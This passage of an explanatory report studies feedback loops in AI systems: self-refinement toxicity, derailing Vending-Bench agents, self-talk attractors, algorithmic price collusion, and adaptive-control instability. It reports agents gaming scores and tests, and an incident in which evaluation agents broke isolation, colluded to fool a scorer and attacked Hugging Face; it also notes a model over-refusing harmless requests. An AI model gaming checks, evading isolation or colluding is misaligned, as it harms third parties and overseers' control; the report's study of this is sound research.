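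Nobody had asked for toxic posts, so a filter for malicious requests would block nothing. Testing with a fixed set of prompts would also miss the problem, because it would collect one post on each topic without feeding back any reactions, while the toxicity builds up over later drafts.

Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment on four models.

| Model | Runs in which posts became more toxic | Tasks with unsafe actions |
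|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would trend upward in about half of the runs, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence and the 85% for Llama is strong. The engagement scores came from GPT-3.5, not from readers, so the experiment doesn't show that real audiences would have the same effect on a model, though some plausibly would.

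Wan and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model lists three to five safety rules for the task before acting, then generates several candidate actions and combines the best of them. Toxicity now rose in 37–53% of runs, roughly what chance would give, and unsafe actions fell to 4–7% of tasks. A much simpler instruction to put safety before the task did better against toxicity on two of the four models, but worse on the other two.

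All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer evidence comes mainly from programming. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, examined agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a measured score. The score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts to improve other algorithms. These rates are not comparable with the 22–33% above, because they also include score gains that were useless but did no harm. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a model that grades its own essays, and similarly counts it as hacking when the model's grades diverge from human ones.

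*COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty tests that made correct programs appear to fail. To do well, a model had to keep the correct program and ignore the test. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the faulty test. Extra training on such cases reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Simulated businesses that derail

In longer runs, a small misreading has more time to cause further errors. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes.

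Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it made no sales and ended with $476, and every model had runs that derailed.

The trigger was usually trivial. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried and failed to stock the goods that morning, before they had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent's next messages described a crisis, and later messages built on that description. In one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and it answered several later reminders to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and cut its deadline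 for a refund from 30 days to one second.

A full memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory had filled up, and across models the date when memory filled was barely correlated with the date when sales stopped (0.17). When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of another model, GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse. This would fit the idea that old messages make an error persist, but long contexts also make models less accurate in general. Replacing the derailed messages with sensible ones and resuming the run would be a more direct test, similar to what Sinha and colleagues did with the sums.

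Agents sometimes recover after derailing. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up early and produced hundreds of useless messages. Then it reread an old email, worked out from the date that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

Later editions are harder. The second lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. In a 2026 edition with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 ended the year with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That average would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed in the first weeks, so the best models now seem to keep a business going far longer than those of early 2025. An average can still hide an occasional collapse, so these scores don't give the rate of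 derailment for current models. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the related point that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Conversations of a model with itself

In the simplest loop of this kind, a model converses with a copy of itself and has no assigned task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the results for Claude Opus 4 in the system card, a report released with the model in May 2025. The prompts were minimal, along the lines of "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared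 an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into, and said it had not trained the model for this. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. Even in automated safety tests where the model had a task or a role, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns.

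One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would double in about seven replies and grow seventeenfold in 30, until it reached some ceiling. This would fit the harmless endings at turn seven, but nobody has confirmed the mechanism. Loops of text can also settle into limit cycles. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text, which ended up alternating between two versions.

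Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared the final replies. The debates started out alike, but each model's debates ended in their own region. For every model, the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the average squared distance to the centre of its own region. The pattern held when the researchers removed the opposing roles or repeated selected debates with different random seeds. The debates were long enough to show that they reach a typical region, but not that they would stay there.

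In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five longer conversations, of 60 messages each, for each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the blissful state in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified which conversations had reached the state, so the exact boundary depends on how that model classifies them.

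With one of these finished conversations in its context, every model that had room to improve answered harmful requests safely more often. The gain was larger after blissful conversations, but those came mostly from different models than the other conversations did, and a conversation about arithmetic also improved DeepSeek's answers. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

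Newer Claude models still drift, but towards other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common main topic in 200 conversations per model. For Claude Opus 4 it was consciousness (about 35%). This figure is lower than the 90–100% above because a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. For Claude Opus 4.6 the most common topic was performativity (about 46%), and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). Mythos Preview's conversations centred most often on uncertainty, according to *Section 7* of the same notes, and 55% of them ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, without collapsing into bliss or emoji.

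## Groups of learning agents that coordinate unasked

The two copies of Claude Opus 4 that drifted into spiritual talk were reading each other's messages. Sellers in a market can influence one another without messages, because each seller's price changes how much the others sell. If pricing software responds to the results, the sellers form a closed loop, and their prices can rise together even though nobody told the programs to cooperate.

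Even a very simple pricing rule can lead sellers to coordinate without being asked to. Suppose two shops sell the same product, customers buy from the cheaper one, and the shops split the sales when their prices are equal. Each shop raises its price by one step after a day with sales and lowers it by one step after a day without. If the shops start at prices of 3 and 7, they move to 4 and 6, then to 5 and 5. Both then sell every day, so both prices rise until they reach the market's ceiling. If the shops start at 3 and 6 instead, they move to 4 and 5, then to 5 and 4, and continue to swap prices indefinitely.

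If a competitor's price never changes, the same rule only keeps the shop's price hovering around it. Prices climb only when both shops adapt, so testing one shop against a fixed price would not reveal the effect. This coordination is fragile because a cleverer competitor could stay one step below the other shop's price and take every sale. Economists are more interested in whether learning programs can find high prices that hold despite the incentive to undercut.

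### Learning to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, the method that sometimes cooperated by accident in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Two simulated firms each had a program that could choose among 15 prices. The program remembered the two prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations, and it kept an estimate of long-run profit for every price in every situation. After each round it updated one of these 3,375 estimates:

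new estimate = (1 − α)·(old estimate) + α·(profit + 0.95·(best estimate in the next situation)).

Here α is the learning rate, and 0.95 means that profit counts for 5% less with each round of delay. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They chose prices at random at first, then did so less often as the simulation went on.

The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. On a scale where 0 is the profit at competitive prices and 1 is the profit a monopolist owning both firms would earn, the programs' profits ended between 0.7 and 0.9. This held across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration.

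At such prices, either firm could earn more in the next round by undercutting the other. An invented example shows why it might not. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, but its competitor then cuts its price too, and both earn 8 for five rounds before prices recover. The cut gains 5 and costs

2·(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) = 8.6,

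so it does not pay. If each round of delay reduced the value of profit to 35% instead of 95%, the cost would be only 1.1, and undercutting would pay. And if the competitor could not remember past prices, it could not punish the cut at all.

The simulations mostly fit this theory. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the weight on the next round to 0.35, the profit measure fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Rounding prices to the nearest step could account for up to about 0.12 of that 0.16. The measure rose slightly at even lower weights, which the theory does not predict. Programs without memory also earned close to competitive profits.

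In the most direct test, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both programs continue with their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Overall, the program forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profit. Across all starting prices, cutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

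After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that a loop that simply returned to its fixed point would be unlikely to do this. Their argument is not decisive, since some stable loops with several variables also amplify a disturbance before it dies out. The results for short-sighted and memoryless programs are better evidence that the threat of punishment keeps prices up.

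Coordination weakened with more firms but did not disappear. The profit measure was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

### Collusion or failure to learn

High prices can also mean that the programs have learned badly. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce, and they produced less than competitive firms would. They produced even less when they had no memory and ignored the future, although such programs cannot punish each other and have no reason to fear punishment. They had probably just failed to learn how to earn more, and a real firm would soon replace such software.

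To test whether this explained their own results, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy. With fairly extensive exploration, both programs were playing a best reply in about half of the simulations, and on average they missed only 0.2% of the profit available to them. The high prices were therefore not simply a failure to find more profitable strategies.

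Other learning methods often do not keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven methods in every combination in a market with identical products. After ten million rounds, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was UCB, a method that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. When it played against itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling, even though a firm could have gained a lot by cutting its price. This looks like the failure to learn that the objection describes.

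Another objection is that the learning takes too long. In the middle of the range of settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That is 97 years if firms change prices every hour, or about a year and seven months if they change them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a firm's goals. It also points out that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm. These are strong reasons to doubt that Q-learning itself would raise prices in practice, but they matter less for a program that starts with a good deal of information about markets.

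### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of each of two firms in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, the model received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written in the previous round. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program.

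Prices rose above the competitive level within runs of only 300 rounds. The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and neither version contained anything that would look suspicious to a regulator. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

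Fish and colleagues then tested whether concern about price wars helped to keep prices up. They restarted the simulation from early rounds of the finished runs, replacing the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The resulting prices were substantially higher. This is good evidence that such a note affects prices, but it explains less about the original runs, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the model's plans mentioned a price war.

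The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products coordinated in another way, by dividing the markets between them.

Whether language models keep prices high depends heavily on how a firm sets them up. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in their market with identical products, where undercutting is especially tempting.

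| Agents competing with their own kind | What they learn from | Where prices ended |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that set a price every round | the full record, including the competitor's prices | well above competitive |
| Language models that issue a range of prices, with probabilities, every 25 or 50 rounds | a summary of their own results | near competitive |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learner | profits | near competitive |
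| UCB | profits | near the ceiling |

To find out which difference between the first two rows mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time, in a market with similar but not identical products. Prices stayed high when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price, and fell most when the researchers hid the competitor's prices or replaced the full record with a summary. Each variant had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

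The model's written reasoning also discussed the competitor, for example how to avoid a price war, in 96–99% of notes with the full record and visible prices, compared with 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices. This fits the punishment account, since a program can hardly respond to a price cut it has no data on.

A competitor that learns quickly enough can also bring high prices down. When the first kind of language-model agent faced a learner that could work out what every possible price would have earned, the learner priced one or two steps below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the language model lowered its price, and both prices fell nearly to the competitive level. Slower learners did worse against the second kind of language-model agent, which took 71–72% of the profit from four of them over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them. Firms therefore have a reason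 to adopt such agents even where prices stay low.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu as empirical support for the concern that pricing algorithms weaken competition. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But software may raise a seller's margin by estimating what customers will pay, which would happen even if the seller had no competitors. Comparing markets where one seller uses the software with markets where all of them do is more informative.

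Each firm can inspect only its own agent. In Fish and colleagues' market, a firm that did so would find a program instructed to maximise profit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures that arise between organisations' agents and that no single organisation's controls can address. High prices set by competing firms' agents are a good example.

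### Conventions that nobody chose

Sellers have opposing interests in each round, since each would like to undercut the other. Agents can also coordinate when they only want to agree, as speakers do when they settle on a word. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two members of a group meet and each proposes a name for something, trying to match the other. Each uses its memory of past rounds to guess what its next partner will say. No member sees the whole group, yet the group usually comes to use one name.

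Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play the naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). The groups reached shared conventions and favoured some names over others, even though the models showed no such preference when tested alone.

That may sound paradoxical, but a small invented model shows how it can happen. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and each agent remembers what its last two partners said. If both said the same name, the agent uses it. If they said different names, it picks A with probability 0.6. An agent with no memories picks either name with equal probability. If x is the share of a large group that says A, then

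x(t+1) = x² + 0.6·2x(1 − x) = 1.2x − 0.2x².

Starting from 50%, the share of A rises to 55%, 60% and 65%, passes 90% after 11 rounds and tends to 100%. A single agent tested with an empty memory would show no preference. An agent first shown one A and one B would favour A by 60 to 40, and the group turns this modest preference into near unanimity. If the agents had no preference even after mixed experiences, the equation would become x(t+1) = x, and chance would decide which name won.

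A committed minority, meaning members who always say the new name whatever the others do, can overturn a convention that is already in place. Suppose a share c of the group always says B, and the rest say whichever name most of their last three partners used. If x is the share of the rest who say A, a random partner says A with probability y = (1 − c)x, so

x(t+1) = 3y² − 2y³.

If everyone outside the committed minority starts with A, the model has a stable fixed point with A still in the majority as long as the minority's share, c, is below 1/9, or 11.1%. With a committed minority of 10%, about 93% of the others keep saying A. With 12%, A dies out. If agents go by their last five partners instead of three, the threshold rises to about 16.5%, because a few encounters with the minority have less influence.

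According to Ashery and colleagues, controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. Real-life estimates range from 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership to as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. Since even the length of memory changes the threshold, figures from human groups are a poor guide to groups of language models.

### The July 2026 incident

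In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

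Nobody had asked the agents to work together. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared an interest in fooling the automated scorer. According to METR, the attack grew out of this effort. The agents divided up the work and developed signals for claiming tasks and telling others to stop, although coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

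The evidence is unusually detailed because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The evidence is weakened more by the investigators having to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident is also a single case, with no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but no contact with each other.

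### Whether copies of one model are separate parts

Most of this coordination was between agents running the same model or one of a few models. If a thousand copies of a model count as one part, their joint behaviour may already have been present in that part, in which case it would not be emergent.

It makes sense to count the copies separately. They share weights, but each has its own context and memory, which also affect what it does. The two shops at the start of this section followed identical rules, but whether their prices climbed depended on where both started. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models of the same general kind kept prices high or let them fall depending on the information each received. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, similarly argue that a model makes an agent's behaviour possible without determining it. If the copies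 are counted separately, each is part of the others' environment.

Shared weights still matter, because copies tend to respond the same way to the same input. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. Strong social influence could explain this, but so could each copy independently having about a 90% chance of joining as soon as it learned of the attack.

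Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing a copy alone, then with recorded messages from other agents, and finally in a live group. In the naming example, a copy shows no preference alone and a 60% preference after a suitable record, while near unanimity appears only in the group. Fish and colleagues' experiment with replaced notes resembles the test with recorded messages, since it measured how one agent responded to a chosen input.

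The agents might also have joined the attack if they had been shown recorded messages instead of live ones. METR reports that they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their peers. A tester could have found this inclination in a single agent, but only if they had thought to show it a request to join an attack.

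The group's achievements are harder to find in any one copy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour strictly, as something that cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the single components. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though it cautioned that confirming this would take more experiments. The clearest cases needed more than one agent, because in them an agent gave up its own chance of success, and sometimes crashed its own run, so that others could learn from the result.

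## How strength, delay and the number of learners make a loop unstable

Most of the groups in the last section settled on something, such as a price, a name or a shared plan. Other loops never settle. The one-variable forecasting loop settles if its feedback strength is between −1 and 1, but in a real system the strength can change while the loop is running, for example if a controller raises its own gain. Delay may make an otherwise safe correction harmful, and several learners that each have little influence may have a large combined influence.

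### Controllers that raise their own gain

An adaptive controller, one of the oldest kinds of learning system, is a program that steers a machine and adjusts its own settings while it runs. Aircraft engineers wanted such controllers because a control surface has much less effect in thin air than in dense air.

Suppose an aircraft's controller commands a correction of k times the deviation at each step, and the control surfaces deliver a fraction e of that correction. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1 − ke, so the loop settles if ke is between 0 and 2. At high altitude, where e might be 0.1, a gain of k = 1 removes only a tenth of the deviation per step, while k = 10 removes all of it. If the aircraft descends to where e is 0.25 and the gain is still 10, the deviation changes sign and grows by half at each step, because it is multiplied by −1.5, so the controller has to lower its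 gain as fast as the air thickens.

The X-15, an American rocket plane, made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 measured oscillations in its own output at around half a cycle per second, where its designers expected instability to show up first. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a set level and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain about as high as it could be without making the aircraft unstable. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flying conditions changed fastest.

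On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA retrospective, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the order of events from the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance weakened the controls during the climb, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. It was pointing 15° to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and then went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was diving upside down. The MH-96 went into a limit cycle, which prevented him from pulling out, and the aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

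Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 to find out whether the controller could have produced this sequence. On a normal flight, the simulated aircraft generally strayed from the planned path by no more than 1% of its maximum altitude. They then cut the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface by 80%, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The heading drifted to about 15°, the aircraft left its path near the peak and spun, and the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle.

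The simulation matches the flight well but not completely. The simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, probably because the model left out the techniques that Adams used, and a wing-rocking manoeuvre that had been excessive on the real flight was normal in the simulation. The 80% loss was also an assumption. The simulation therefore shows that a sudden loss of control could have set off the sequence, but not that it did. It also implies that the adaptive loop played a limited part in the accident, since the drift and the spin came before the limit cycle.

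Dydek and colleagues then gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability. The aircraft recovered from the same failure, and they concluded that all of the roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. One simulated failure is not enough to support that conclusion. In the later article *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) wrote only that the interaction between controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

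### Proofs that leave out the fast parts

A proof of stability applies to a model of the machine, and the model always leaves something out. Engineers often ignore dynamics that are much faster than the motion they want to control, such as the bending of a wing or the reaction time of a motor. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these omitted dynamics can destabilize adaptive controllers that were proved stable without them. Certain steady oscillations in the commands, or a persistent disturbance in the measurements, could drive the gain up without limit, until it excited the fast dynamics and the loop became unstable.

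In a simplified example, a controller shrinks a deviation x at the rate kx, while a steady wind adds to it at the rate w. The controller also raises its gain k at the rate x², so k grows as long as any deviation remains. The wind keeps the deviation near w/k and never lets it reach zero, so k keeps growing, roughly as the cube root of time. If the machine responds instantly, the loop is stable for every positive k.

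If the machine reacts a tenth of a second late, the loop is stable only while k is below π/(2 × 0.1), or about 15.7. If w is 1 and k starts near zero, the gain takes a little over 21 minutes to reach that limit. During those minutes the deviation falls to about 0.06, so the controller keeps improving, judged by deviation, until it starts to oscillate.

When the journal published the paper in 1985, an editor wrote that adaptive-control researchers had already been discussing it for years. An earlier version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), covered a wide class of adaptive algorithms, so the problem was not limited to one design. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later solved part of it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. They keep the controller's adjustable settings within a boundary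 and prove that it then tolerates unmodelled dynamics, provided the system is linear and the controller can measure its whole state. In the example above, an upper limit of 10 on k would be enough, but a designer who does not know about the delay has no way to choose that limit.

Other learning systems could raise their own feedback strength in a similar way. Suppose a video platform gives its recommender more of the screen whenever the recommender's predictions improve. The extra space gives the recommender more influence over what people watch, which can make its predictions more accurate still. Each increase in space looks justified by the measured results but brings the loop closer to its threshold.

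### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can also destabilise a loop that moves in steps. Let x(t) be the deviation from a target, and suppose that each correction is k times the deviation as it stood d steps ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

This loop settles only if k is between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The table gives the upper limit for three delays and shows how a deviation of 1 that appears at step 0 changes when k = 1.

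| Delay d | Upper limit for k | Deviation at steps 0 to 10 with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 |

With no delay, k = 1 is the best correction because it removes the whole deviation in one step. With a one-step delay, the same correction makes the deviation oscillate endlessly, and with a two-step delay the oscillations grow. In the last row, the deviation returns to zero by step 3, but the controller is still responding to old readings of 1 and pushes it down to −2.

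The formula comes from the edge of stability, where the deviation oscillates forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting such an oscillation into the rule shows that, as k rises, the first one to appear repeats every 4d + 2 steps and occurs at k = 2sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is the same limit in another form. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest correction that keeps the loop stable.

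A lender might adjust its approval standards every month but learn whether a loan has gone bad only after a year. Here d = 12, so the lender can safely correct at most 12.6% of the measured error each month. If it corrects slightly more, its standards will swing from strict to loose and back about every 50 months. Someone looking at its records might easily mistake these swings for the effect of the business cycle.

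Delay does not make every loop unstable. If the forecasting service from the start of the report published the count from three days ago instead of yesterday's, the rule would be x(t+1) = a + b·x(t−2). This is equivalent to three separate loops taking turns, each with the same strength b as before, so the delay does not change whether the count settles. Delay is a risk for a model that moves a step at a time, because its corrections based on old feedback can accumulate. A model that developers fit from scratch to old data may only settle more slowly.

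An operator can also stop the corrections from piling up by waiting. If the delay is two steps and the controller acts only at every third step, each action is based on a measurement that includes the full effect of the last one, and the upper limit for k returns to 2. The drawback is that a new disturbance may go uncorrected for several steps. The operator can instead make smaller corrections at every step. With d = 2, the deviation then settles without overshooting only if k is at most 4/27, or about 0.15.

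### Learners that chase each other

Several weak influences can together make a loop unstable. Suppose a group of forecasters all predict that today's outcome will equal yesterday's, and today's outcome is 1 minus 0.2 times the sum of their forecasts. With one forecaster, b = −0.2 and the outcome settles quickly. With four, b = −0.8 and it still settles. With six, b = −1.2 and the outcome swings more and more widely, although each forecaster uses the same method as before. Testing the forecasters one at a time would miss this, because each alone gives b = −0.2.

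These forecasters all want to be right, but learners can also have opposing interests, and then even two may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) models two players who gradually shift towards moves that have scored well and slowly forget old results. A win scores 1, a loss −1, and a tie gives one player 0.5. Their play approaches a limit cycle when a tie gives the other player 0.025, and becomes chaotic when it gives that player −0.365.

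To find out how common this is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Each of two players had 50 moves. The computer drew a payoff for each player for every combination of moves and then kept the payoffs fixed. Each player kept a score for each move and updated it by the rule

new score = (1 − α)·(old score) + (the move's average payoff against the opponent's current play).

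A player chose each move with probability proportional to e^(β·score). Here α is the rate of forgetting and β is how strongly the scores affect choices. Economists have found that rules of this family describe reasonably well how people learn simple games.

The ratio β/α works like a gain. If one move's payoff is always 1 higher than another's, its score ends up 1/α higher, so the player prefers it by odds of e^(β/α) to 1. With β = 0.05, the odds are 1.65 to 1 when α = 0.1 and 148 to 1 when α = 0.01. A player with a long memory (small α) therefore chooses a slightly better move almost every time, and the opponent then has to react to that.

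The simulations were consistent with this. Play settled when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss. With long memories and less strictly opposed interests, it went into limit cycles or chaos. In the most extreme case, a move could be very likely for a while before its probability fell as low as 10^(−72). Galla and Farmer add that parameter values fitted to laboratory experiments put real people near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used small games.

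Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players. For games with very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that play settles on a single fixed point only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where e is 2.718. Players therefore have to forget faster as their number grows. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.5 for 101. When the players' interests conflict, the unstable region grows without limit as players join, so the chance that any given kind of learner will settle falls towards zero. When their interests agree, many fixed points replace the single one, and where the group ends up depends on where it began.

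The large numbers in this result come from calculation, because the simulations could not get close to them. A game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion payoffs. The largest group that Sanders and colleagues compared with the theory had five players with four moves each, and these small games often settled where the theory predicted they would not. The theory also assumes that everyone's payoff depends on what everyone else does.

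Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that a broad class of learning rules cannot become chaotic, however many players there are, if each player has two options and only one other player affects each player's payoff. Limit cycles remain possible. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found that even with two players and two options, play failed to settle when the players learned quickly and their best replies went round in a circle. This happens, for example, when one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The number of learners is therefore a poor guide to stability unless we also know who affects whom and how fast they learn.

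### Many predictors of one outcome

Machine-learning models that predict the same outcome are a special case in which each model affects all the others. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In their setup, the outcome depends on features of each case, and each predictor gives the features positive weights that add up to 1. The more weight the predictors together give to a feature, the less that feature raises the outcome. Predictor i has influence λ(i), and the total influence is L. After each round, every predictor shifts weight, at a learning rate η, towards the features that would have reduced its squared error.

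This loop has exactly one performatively stable set of models, which is also optimal. Piliouras and Yu prove that the predictors reach it if they start with some weight on every feature, learn slowly enough for the given amount of influence, and meet a few technical conditions. They also prove that for any fixed learning rate, the loop is chaotic above some level of total influence. The safe learning rate therefore falls as the influence rises.

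With two features and identical predictors, a single number describes the whole loop, namely the weight p on the first feature. It changes by the rule

p(t+1) = p(t)/(p(t) + (1 − p(t))·e^(s(p(t) − q))),

where q is the stable weight and s measures how steeply the predictors react. Near q, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − s·q(1 − q). In the example that Piliouras and Yu simulated, q is 0.7 and s is 20η(1 + L), so the stable point holds only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.476. At a learning rate of 0.05, this allows a total influence of up to 8.5. If each predictor has an influence of 1, eight of them settle and nine do not. In the simulation, a total influence of 14 made both the weight and the prediction error chaotic, and this persisted when the predictors estimated their errors from small samples.

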